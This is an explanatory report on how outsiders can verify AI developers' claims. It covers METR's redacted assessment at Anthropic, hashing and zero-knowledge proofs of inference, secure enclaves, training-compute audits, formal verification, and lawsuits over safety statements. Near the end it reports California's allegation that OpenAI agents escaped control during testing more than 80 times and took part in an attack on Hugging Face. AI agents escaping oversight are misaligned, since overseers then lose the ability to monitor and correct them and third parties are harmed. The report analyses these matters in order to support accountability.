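Readers lost nothing to redaction in the misalignment review, even though Anthropic had the most power there, but they lost a great deal in the November assessment. This is probably because the evidence differed in sensitivity. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November team had seen how the company trains its models.

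On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people. They had company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compared the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors inside large banks.

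Under these terms Anthropic gave up its veto. The Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic may demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, confidential legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

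These limits are tighter than the ones METR described three weeks later, when it wrote that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the assessment. METR had started the assessment in August, so an earlier agreement may have applied. METR's next assessment should show whether the new terms make a difference. The difference may be small, because a category such as model architecture could cover much of how Anthropic improves its models.

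### What the redactions removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opened with a warning about its redactions and included a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The missing material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

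As a result, readers can examine the benchmark analysis much more closely than the explanation for its results. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI are among the redactions. METR also reported no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This may be its most worrying conclusion, since a shortage of data or computing power could otherwise slow progress. But readers can't see what METR examined to reach it.

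The redactions matter more because much of the evidence they hide was ambiguous. METR said this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. If the redactions had covered a simple measurement, readers would have needed to trust only that METR copied it correctly. Instead, they also have to trust METR's judgement, and another competent team might have judged the evidence differently.

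Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up their research. This is a serious argument, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger that METR was investigating. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were necessary for safety.

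In the 2025 pilot, METR judged Anthropic's redactions against both the company's interests and the public's, and found them reasonable. This time, according to Brinsa, it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement much more "than would be ideal".

Someone else could still examine the evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. A second evaluator with the same access might not detect false records any better than METR, but it could tell the public whether METR's interpretation was the only reasonable one.

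### What still depends on METR's word

The best-supported finding is that Anthropic's public claim left out doubts that appeared in its private report. METR read both versions, and Anthropic let it publish the comparison. McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, including that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine. The benchmark analysis supports some acceleration, but its range is too wide to show whether Anthropic's pace has doubled.

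Readers have to trust METR on the overall estimate of about two, the share due to AI and the absence of bottlenecks. Its disclosures help them decide how much to trust it. METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising redactions. It criticised them anyway, which is some evidence of independence.

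METR in turn had to trust Anthropic's records. Its staff could compare different sources and question the people who produced them, but they couldn't run the unreleased models to confirm the scores. Ruling out deliberate falsification would require something closer to the constant monitoring that Brundage and colleagues propose for their higher assurance levels.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, so the public can't use the assessment to judge how much computing power Anthropic uses for safety.

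## Proving claims with cryptography, hardware and formal methods

METR took the benchmark scores of Anthropic's unreleased models from the company's own records because it couldn't run the models itself. For some narrow claims, mathematics or specially designed chips can replace part of the trust this requires. A developer can prove that a file hasn't changed, that a particular model wrote a particular answer, or that a program never makes a certain kind of error, and a sceptic can check the proof without relying on an evaluator's judgement. These methods take anywhere from a few minutes of computing to more than 90 times the computing needed to run the model.

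### Fingerprints that fix a file

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. With SHA-256, the string for "hello" begins 2cf24d and the string for "Hello" begins 185f8d. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a hash can identify a file. A developer can publish a file's hash to commit itself to that file without revealing it.

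Suppose an evaluator has written 1,000 secret test questions, a developer has finished a model, and neither trusts the other. They could proceed like this:

1. The evaluator adds a long random number to the file of questions, hashes the result and publishes the hash.
2. The developer does the same with the model's weights.
3. The developer runs the model on the questions, and the evaluator scores the answers.
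4. The evaluator publishes the questions and the random number. Anyone can hash them again and compare the result with the hash from step 1.

If the hashes match, the evaluator can't have swapped in harder questions after seeing the model. An auditor who later gets access to the model can also compare hashes to check that the developer hasn't replaced the weights with a version retrained on the questions. Hashing even a terabyte of weights takes well under an hour.

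The random number prevents guessing. If a developer hashed only the test score, anyone could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

The evaluator can also reveal one question and keep the rest secret. It hashes each question, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, and publishes that hash. With a million questions, it can prove that a particular one was in the set by revealing 20 other hashes, or 640 bytes.

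A developer could abuse commitments by publishing many and opening only the flattering one, so readers need a complete public list of them. The larger problem, in step 3, is that the developer could commit to one model and run another, and the hashes would still match.

### Proofs that a committed model gave an answer

A developer can close that gap with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows other people that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Here, the developer proves that the committed weights produce this reply to this request, while keeping the weights secret.

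Such a proof is useful only if checking it takes much less work than running the model. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large grids of numbers called matrices. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. To check a claimed *C* = *A* × *B*, a sceptic can pick a random list of 10,000 numbers, *r*, and test whether *A* × (*B* × *r*) equals *C* × *r*. That takes 300 million multiplications, over 3,000 times fewer. A wrong *C* will almost certainly fail, as long as the sceptic picks *r* after the developer has fixed *C*. Modern proof systems use related random checks, but encode the numbers so the sceptic never sees them. They also derive the random choices from a hash of the developer's committed work, so the sceptic needn't be present.

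According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Anthropic had publicly promised a prototype of this kind. It delivered one on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, describes two phases. The provider first publishes a commitment to one exact set of weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. After the model answers a request, a GPU reprocesses the text and produces the proof.

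Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. A single Nvidia H100 chip proved about 110 tokens (word fragments) a second when it handled 24 requests together, a batch that took almost four minutes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and that an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. Proving took 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. FlashProve is still much faster than the only earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

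Proving a reply takes 72 times as much GPU time as generating it, so a provider is unlikely to prove every reply, but it could prove a sample. If it answers a million requests of similar length a day, and an outsider later picks 1,000 at random and demands proofs, the provider's GPU time would rise by about 7%. If the provider had secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, the chance of the sample missing all of them would be about 1 in 23,000 (0.99^1000).

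FlashProve could also support claims about test scores. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for models whose weights are private. At the rates above, one H100 could prove the answers to 1,000 test questions of 1,024 tokens each in about 2.6 hours. An evaluator would need almost five hours to check the proofs one after another, which is acceptable for an audit. But FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request, and a model working alone on a software task may produce far more. Сизов reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy FlashProve.

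### Rounding and cheaper checks

FlashProve proves the calculations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while companies usually serve models with faster arithmetic that rounds differently. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the two versions can give different replies on long texts, or when two possible next words are almost equally likely. When the replies differ, an honest provider can't prove the one it sent.

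Song, an independent researcher, proposes leaving the provider's software unchanged, recording its calculations, and proving only a random sample of them, with a tolerance for rounding. By default, the system is designed to catch a provider if at least half of the computation is wrong. In that case, each sample has at least an even chance of finding an error, so the probability that all 105 samples miss is at most 1 in 2^105. Even after 2^64 attempts, the provider would have less than one chance in a trillion of cheating successfully.

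Song acknowledges that the guarantee has a gap, since a provider could let a cheaper model write just under half of every reply and always pass. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would raise the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the proving work by about 6.6.

Other methods save much more time by weakening the guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's protocol commits to the record of a run in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only a few of the recorded values. But its guarantee depends on a substitute model leaving recognisably different values, an assumption about model behaviour that cryptography does not prove.

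*TOPLOC* describes compact fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, which detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in the researchers' tests. Song objects that checking the fingerprints requires the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't check them. An evaluator working inside the company might be able to.

### Chips that report what they are running

Secure enclaves were rare on AI chips in 2020, but Nvidia now builds similar protection into its AI chips. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still listed the lack of support for several linked GPUs as the main limitation. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that encrypts data on the links between GPUs.

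An enclave can give outsiders evidence of what software it started with. This is called remote attestation, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the usual procedure:

1. The outsider sends the machine a fresh random number.
2. The chip hashes the code and settings with which the enclave started.
3. It signs that hash and the random number with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for.
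4. The outsider checks the signature, confirms that the random number is the one they sent (otherwise the report could be an old copy), and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

Attestation usually takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip just runs the model. But outsiders have to trust the manufacturer's design and keys, as well as anyone with physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that enclaves are designed to resist hostile software, not physical attackers. A hospital that rents a cloud server may be satisfied with the cloud company's physical security. But if an AI developer runs its own data centre, the people with physical access work for the company making the claim.

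Apple uses attestation to support a privacy claim it makes to ordinary customers. When an iPhone can't handle an AI request, it can send the request to Private Cloud Compute, a service that Apple says its own staff can't see inside. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out any special access for engineers, even during a serious outage. Apple promised to publish every version of the servers' software and record it in a log that nobody can alter undetected. Phones will send data only to servers that can attest to running "publicly listed software" (Apple, quoted in Willison, 2024). A researcher who finds a back door in that software can therefore publicize it, and Apple can't avoid the problem by secretly running a different version.

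Apple still uses human auditors for part of this, and commissioned an independent examination of its controls over the system that provisions the servers. The claim also now depends on more companies. In June 2026 Apple announced it was expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centres, and Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, reported that the new Siri would run on Nvidia's chips.

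Customers of the leading AI developers can't get similar evidence. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI didn't offer attested answers through their APIs. It estimated that existing infrastructure could be adapted within two or three years if a regulator required it. Anthropic has sketched a design, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, in which a server releases the keys to encrypted prompts and weights only to a machine that has proved which software it is running. Anthropic would still rely on its computing suppliers for physical security.

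### Running an audit inside an enclave

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation to solve the problem in step 3 of the hashing example. The developer sends its encrypted weights to an enclave, and the auditor sends an encrypted test. Neither can see the other's material. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. A customer who later uses the model in another enclave can check that the model's hash matches the one in the statement.

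Schnabl and colleagues built this on Amazon's enclaves with a small Llama model. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. At the prices listed in the paper, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 versus $0.12 per 100,000 tokens). The ratio of 21.7 in the paper's introduction compares a conventional processor without an enclave to a GPU. The researchers think that newer GPUs with built-in protection could bring the overhead down to as little as five times.

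They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version, so the attested score was for a weaker model than a company would probably sell. Everyone had to trust Amazon, which made the enclaves. Repeating the audit on other manufacturers' chips would let sceptics choose which manufacturer to trust, but would give thieves more places to attack, since one broken enclave could leak the weights.

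### Training data and computing power

Proofs about how a developer trained a model are still research proposals. *ZKPROV* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs of which dataset a language model was trained on, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes them for the training itself. With FlashProve, proving a model's answer takes 72 times as long as generating it. If the same ratio held for training, the same chips would need almost 18 years to prove every step of a 90-day run.

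Spot checks would take less computation. A developer could save the weights at regular intervals during training and publish a hash of each copy and of the data used in between. An inspector would then pick some intervals at random, and the developer would have to show that training on the stated data turns one copy into the next, allowing for small rounding differences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests a rule for international agreements under which developers would give an independent body cryptographic commitments to all such copies and data without revealing them.

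If a training run has 10,000 intervals and the developer lied about 1% of them, checking 300 would expose the lie about 95% of the time. But if the developer lied about just one interval, in which it taught the model something dangerous, the same check would have a 3% chance of finding it.

A developer could also pass every check on its declared run and not disclose another. Measuring computing power can help reveal the undeclared run. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations. An H100 performs up to about 10^15 operations a second, and in training it might reach 30% to 50% of that. On 10,000 such chips, the declared run should take between 21 and 35 days. If electricity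 records show that the chips were in heavy use for 90 days, the inspector should ask what they were used for during the other two months.

A gap might have an innocent explanation, since companies also use chips to serve customers and run experiments. The method also assumes that the inspector knows about all the chips. If a developer rented more under another company's name, using them would not create a gap.

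### Proofs about software

Formal verification works on the software around a model, such as the programs that isolate it or handle its files. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published the largest demonstration so far of AI doing this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that many other programs reuse.

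Claude started with a test program that feeds data to a library. It worked on the compiled version, the instructions that a processor runs, and wrote a proof that the program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Testing can't establish this because there are too many possible inputs to try, about 10^240 of just 100 bytes. In some cases the proof was impossible at first because the library had a bug, which Claude found and patched.

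Human experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. According to Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Claude wrote a billion lines of proof for software libraries. People couldn't read that much, but they don't need to. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, verified program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, so it doesn't matter if the AI makes things up.

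The guarantee covers only memory errors in single-threaded programs compiled for a type of processor called RISC-V. It doesn't extend to a phone whose processor runs different instructions, or to an app that uses the library in ways the test program doesn't. The proof also wouldn't rule out a library that works correctly but sends its users' passwords to a stranger.

People have to decide what to prove, and they can get it wrong. A sorting program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the requirement "the output is in order". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make this point in response to a report by the head of Anthropic's coding tool that Claude had formalised some of the company's software and produced 16 sets of fixes. They accept that the bugs were real but say such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. They work for a company that sells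 formal verification, so they might be expected to stress the need for experts, but the sorting example shows the difficulty is real.

FlashProve has the same weakness. Anthropic proved the protocol sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but Pogorelec reports that the company doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. The program that produces FlashProve's proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in that program can't make a false claim pass if the checking program is sound, but it could leak information about the weights.

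### When the proof is right and the conclusion is wrong

Even a flawless proof can mislead someone who takes it for a broader claim.

| What someone has proved | What a reader might conclude | How the conclusion could be false |
|---|---|---|
| These weights wrote this answer | The answer is reliable | The right model gave bad advice |
| This model scored 98% on this safety test | The model is safe | The test had no questions about cyberattacks |
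| A genuine chip started the approved software | Customers' data is secure | The approved software has a flaw |
| The declared training run used the declared data | The developer has trained nothing dangerous | It trained a second model on rented chips |
| The code makes no memory errors on these inputs | Attackers can't get in | An administrator chose a weak password |

Knowing which weights ran isn't enough to predict how the model will behave, because a company can change the model's hidden instructions, tools or filters after an audit. Song's design addresses part of this problem by committing the provider to the hidden instructions as well as the weights.

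A hash can also be too strict. If a developer changes one of a model's billions of parameters, the model may behave exactly as before, but its hash will no longer match that of the audited version. Somebody then has to judge whether the change was important enough to repeat the tests.

The quality of the test is also a matter of judgement. *AI Identity* (2026) observes that an enclave will faithfully run whatever code it receives. In Schnabl and colleagues' proposed scheme, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test beforehand. If they leave out the model's most dangerous capability, the enclave will still sign the score.

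## Legal responsibility for what a developer says

A cryptographic signature can show that a statement hasn't changed since a company published it. Someone who wants to sue the company over the statement also needs to know who made it, when, and whether the law allows such a suit. Courts have dealt with these questions for decades, mostly in cases about ordinary products and company shares.

### Dates, copies and names

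A claim is attributable if it has a date and comes from a named organisation or person that others can hold accountable for it. The date matters because courts usually judge a statement against what the company knew at the time. An outsider also needs a copy of the claim, since a company can quickly edit a web page.

In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) begins by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls and responds, "Not so." According to a footnote, the state's lawyers last visited the page on the day they filed the suit. Florida also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

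A company is generally responsible for what it publishes on its own website, even if nobody signed it, as was the case with the parental controls page. Signatures and filing rules mainly affect who else is responsible and how easily outsiders can prove what the company said.

| | Unsigned page of values | Published safety framework | Share prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and copy | Often undated, so outsiders rely on archives | Usually dated, and California requires large developers to publish and justify important changes within 30 days | Filed permanently with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
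| Who is responsible | The company | The company | The company, the executives and directors who sign, and the banks that sell the shares |
| Who can enforce it | Consumer protection agencies, and sometimes customers | In California, the attorney general | The SEC and people who bought the shares |

A company that offers shares to the American public files a registration statement, which consists mainly of the prospectus. The chief executive, the senior finance officers and most of the directors sign it. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the document contains an important falsehood or omits a fact needed to keep it from misleading readers. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors, but not the company, can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

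Adding "we believe" to a claim gives a company only limited protection from liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. "We believe our models are safe" could be misleading in a prospectus if nobody had tested them.

Warning that something might happen can also mislead if it already has. Facebook told investors that people might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue over those warnings. An investor might compare this with Anthropic's warning that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research, since Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic could reply that it is much less clear whether it had crossed the threshold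 than whether Facebook's data had been misused.

### How regulators decide that a statement is deceptive

Most buyers of AI products own no shares in the developer, so they depend on consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, set out its test in 1983, and many states use something similar:

1. The company made a representation. It can be an explicit statement, an implication, or an omission that makes the rest misleading.
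2. The representation is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably. If the company aimed it at a particular group, such as parents, the FTC considers how that group would understand it. The agency doesn't have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone.
3. The representation is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

The FTC applied this test to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent tests found that the tool was right 53% of the time on general text, barely better than chance. Accuracy is the main reason to buy a detector, so the claim was material. Workado settled in 2025 and agreed not to advertise its products' accuracy without good evidence.

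The FTC also requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A developer that advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers without checking could therefore break the law even if later research showed that the chatbot was safe.

### Puffery

Companies can escape liability for a statement too vague for anyone to rely on, which courts call puffery. Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000, a federal appeals court held that the slogan by itself was puffery because nobody can measure "better" pizza. The court thought the slogan became misleading when Papa John's used it alongside specific comparisons of sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the comparisons affected what customers bought.

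Courts often treat corporate principles the same way. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had broken its code of conduct, which he had publicly promoted. Shareholders argued that the code had misled them about how the company's leaders behaved. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected their claim, calling the code "inherently aspirational". The judges reasoned that a code describes how staff ought to act and doesn't imply that everyone always complies. By that reasoning, investors would struggle to win a case based only on a developer's statement that "We put safety first".

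A company can lose this protection when it knows facts that contradict a reassuring statement. Massey Energy, an American coal company, told investors that safety was its top priority and published low accident rates. In 2010, an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. Investors alleged that Massey had understated its accidents, and in 2012 a judge let their case continue. The company that had since bought Massey settled for $265 million. Investors could try to prove the accident rates false, and the rates also made it harder to dismiss the general statements about safety as slogans.

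Investors have also lost because a company showed that its generic statements had no effect. Goldman Sachs had told investors that "Our clients' interests always come first". They sued after regulators accused the bank of selling clients an investment that another client had helped design and was betting against. In 2023, after 13 years of litigation, including an appeal to the Supreme Court, an appeals court decided that the investors couldn't sue as a class because Goldman had shown that its generic statements hadn't affected the share price.

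Most of these cases involved investors, whom courts expect to be fairly sceptical. A judge might treat the same vague assurance differently if a company gave it to parents choosing an app for their children.

### The eight states' suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. The eight states filed separately in their own courts, but their complaints share lawyers and large parts of their text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged suicide or violence, reinforced users' delusions, or gave dangerous medical advice.

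Arizona's five counts against OpenAI illustrate the legal theories well, as Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC*. Three allege deception. The state accuses OpenAI of making false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app store ratings, of hiding features that make users dependent on ChatGPT, and of hiding hacking incidents that resulted from insecure testing. The other two counts allege unfairness, over weak age checks and testing and over unlicensed advice on medicine, law and accounting. A state could win on unfairness even if a court dismissed every safety statement as puffery.

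A state could prove some of the challenged statements misleading more easily than others. The assessments in the right-hand column are based on the deception test and the earlier cases.

| OpenAI's statement | What a state would probably have to overcome |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" | It resembles puffery, and no product is reliable for every use |
| The app suits users from the age of 12 or 13 | An age rating is specific, but people can disagree about how much risk it implies |
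| OpenAI will put more computing power into safety research | A broken promise is deceptive only if the company didn't mean to keep it, or kept repeating it after giving up |
| People oversee OpenAI's systems | The state needs internal records to show how much oversight there was |

The third row refers to OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people, over the next four years. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. The pledge is easy to attribute because it has a number, a date and two named authors. But the four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI could argue that it used the computing power for other safety work. Even a precise promise may be hard to enforce through a law designed for false statements of fact.

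OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's statement that users must be at least 13 and need permission from a parent or guardian if they are under 18. OpenAI also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures don't disprove the central allegation, because a small number of teenagers could come to serious harm without changing the averages much.

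A better defence is that OpenAI never promised perfection. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company said that "no system can be perfect" but that it would keep working with experts on further safeguards. OpenAI also said it wanted industry-wide policies. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, with parental controls. Courts will have to decide whether OpenAI was as cautious in what it told parents earlier.

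Executives' interviews have become evidence too. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman as telling Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. The remark has a date, and Altman made it under his own name. But because it is a candid admission of risk, it may help the states more in showing what OpenAI's leaders knew than in showing that they deceived anyone.

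The states want civil penalties, the deletion of data, and court orders that could stop advanced testing until OpenAI adopts particular safeguards. Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman in October, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reported. The FTC has reportedly demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, including marketing materials.

The suits were still in early stages at the beginning of December, with no reported ruling on whether OpenAI's statements were deceptive. In Florida's suit, time had already gone to deciding which court should hear it, and a federal judge sent it back to state court in September, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The cases may never produce a ruling on puffery, because OpenAI could settle, as Meta did in August 2026 when it agreed to an $18 billion settlement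 with nearly every state over children's safety on social media.

### California and the Hugging Face attack

California sued OpenAI a month later over more specific assurances. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, the July attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. California says OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, broke its own internal policies, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

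A court can check these assurances against evidence much more easily than it can decide whether a chatbot is "trustworthy". Logs should show whether anyone was monitoring the agents, and OpenAI's policies should show what it told its staff to do. An escape doesn't by itself prove that the assurances were misleading, since good security sometimes fails. California will need to show that OpenAI's precautions were worse than its statements would have led people to expect.

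OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He also promised to keep sharing information with the attorney general, Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. But California says the company answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A judge can order OpenAI to hand over more, which no researcher working from public documents can do.

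OpenAI may argue that its statements about research weren't advertising, but California's courts have taken a broad view of what counts as commercial speech. Nike issued press releases and letters defending the conditions in its suppliers' factories, and an activist sued it for lying. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that such statements could count as commercial speech, because Nike was describing its own business to keep its customers. Nike settled before a trial.

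California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, and the appeals court accepted roughly 240,000 violations.

Individuals usually find it harder than states to sue over a safety promise. Hawaii resident Tamlyn Hunt sued OpenAI over its safety commitments. According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Hunt hadn't shown a sufficient injury and that public nuisance law doesn't cover "potential and abstract harm". An attorney general can often act before anyone has suffered a loss, which makes state enforcement especially important for promises about disasters that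 haven't happened.

### What the AI statutes require

Deception law applies only to what a company chooses to say, but newer laws compel developers to make certain claims. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

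| Law | What developers must disclose | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The state's emergency office receives incident reports, and the attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework, and incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
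| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | A safety framework, a report before each new or modified frontier model, and audit results | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
| The EU's AI Act, for general-purpose models since August 2025 | A public summary of training data, technical documents for the regulator on request, and serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | The European Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models itself |

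SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a California court can now treat a breach of a framework as a violation of the law. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its framework faced only embarrassment, unless someone could show that it had deceived people.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. It defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A false statement about how a chatbot treats one distressed teenager would fall outside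 this rule, but consumer protection law could still apply.

The rule could be difficult to apply, for example to Anthropic's August claim about the speed of its research, which left out doubts that appeared in its private report. A regulator would first have to decide whether the claim concerned catastrophic risk. It would then have to show that the missing doubts were important, and Anthropic could reply that "not yet by a factor of 2" matched its honest central estimate.

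The first public dispute under SB 53 also concerned wording. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. The framework could be read as requiring those safeguards for any model with "High" cyber capability, or only for one that could also work independently for long periods. Because the law makes companies follow their frameworks, it also gives them a reason to defend the least demanding reading. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

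Illinois addresses part of this problem by requiring large frontier developers to undergo independent annual audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to do so. California has started to regulate the auditors themselves. The Transparency Coalition reports that one new law, SB 813, brings interested groups together to set audit standards, and that another, AB 1405, bars unregistered people and firms from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors.

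The maximum fines vary widely. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving regulators misleading information. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum is $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue. Such a company would probably worry more about a consumer protection suit in California than about SB 53.

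### Whether liability rewards vagueness

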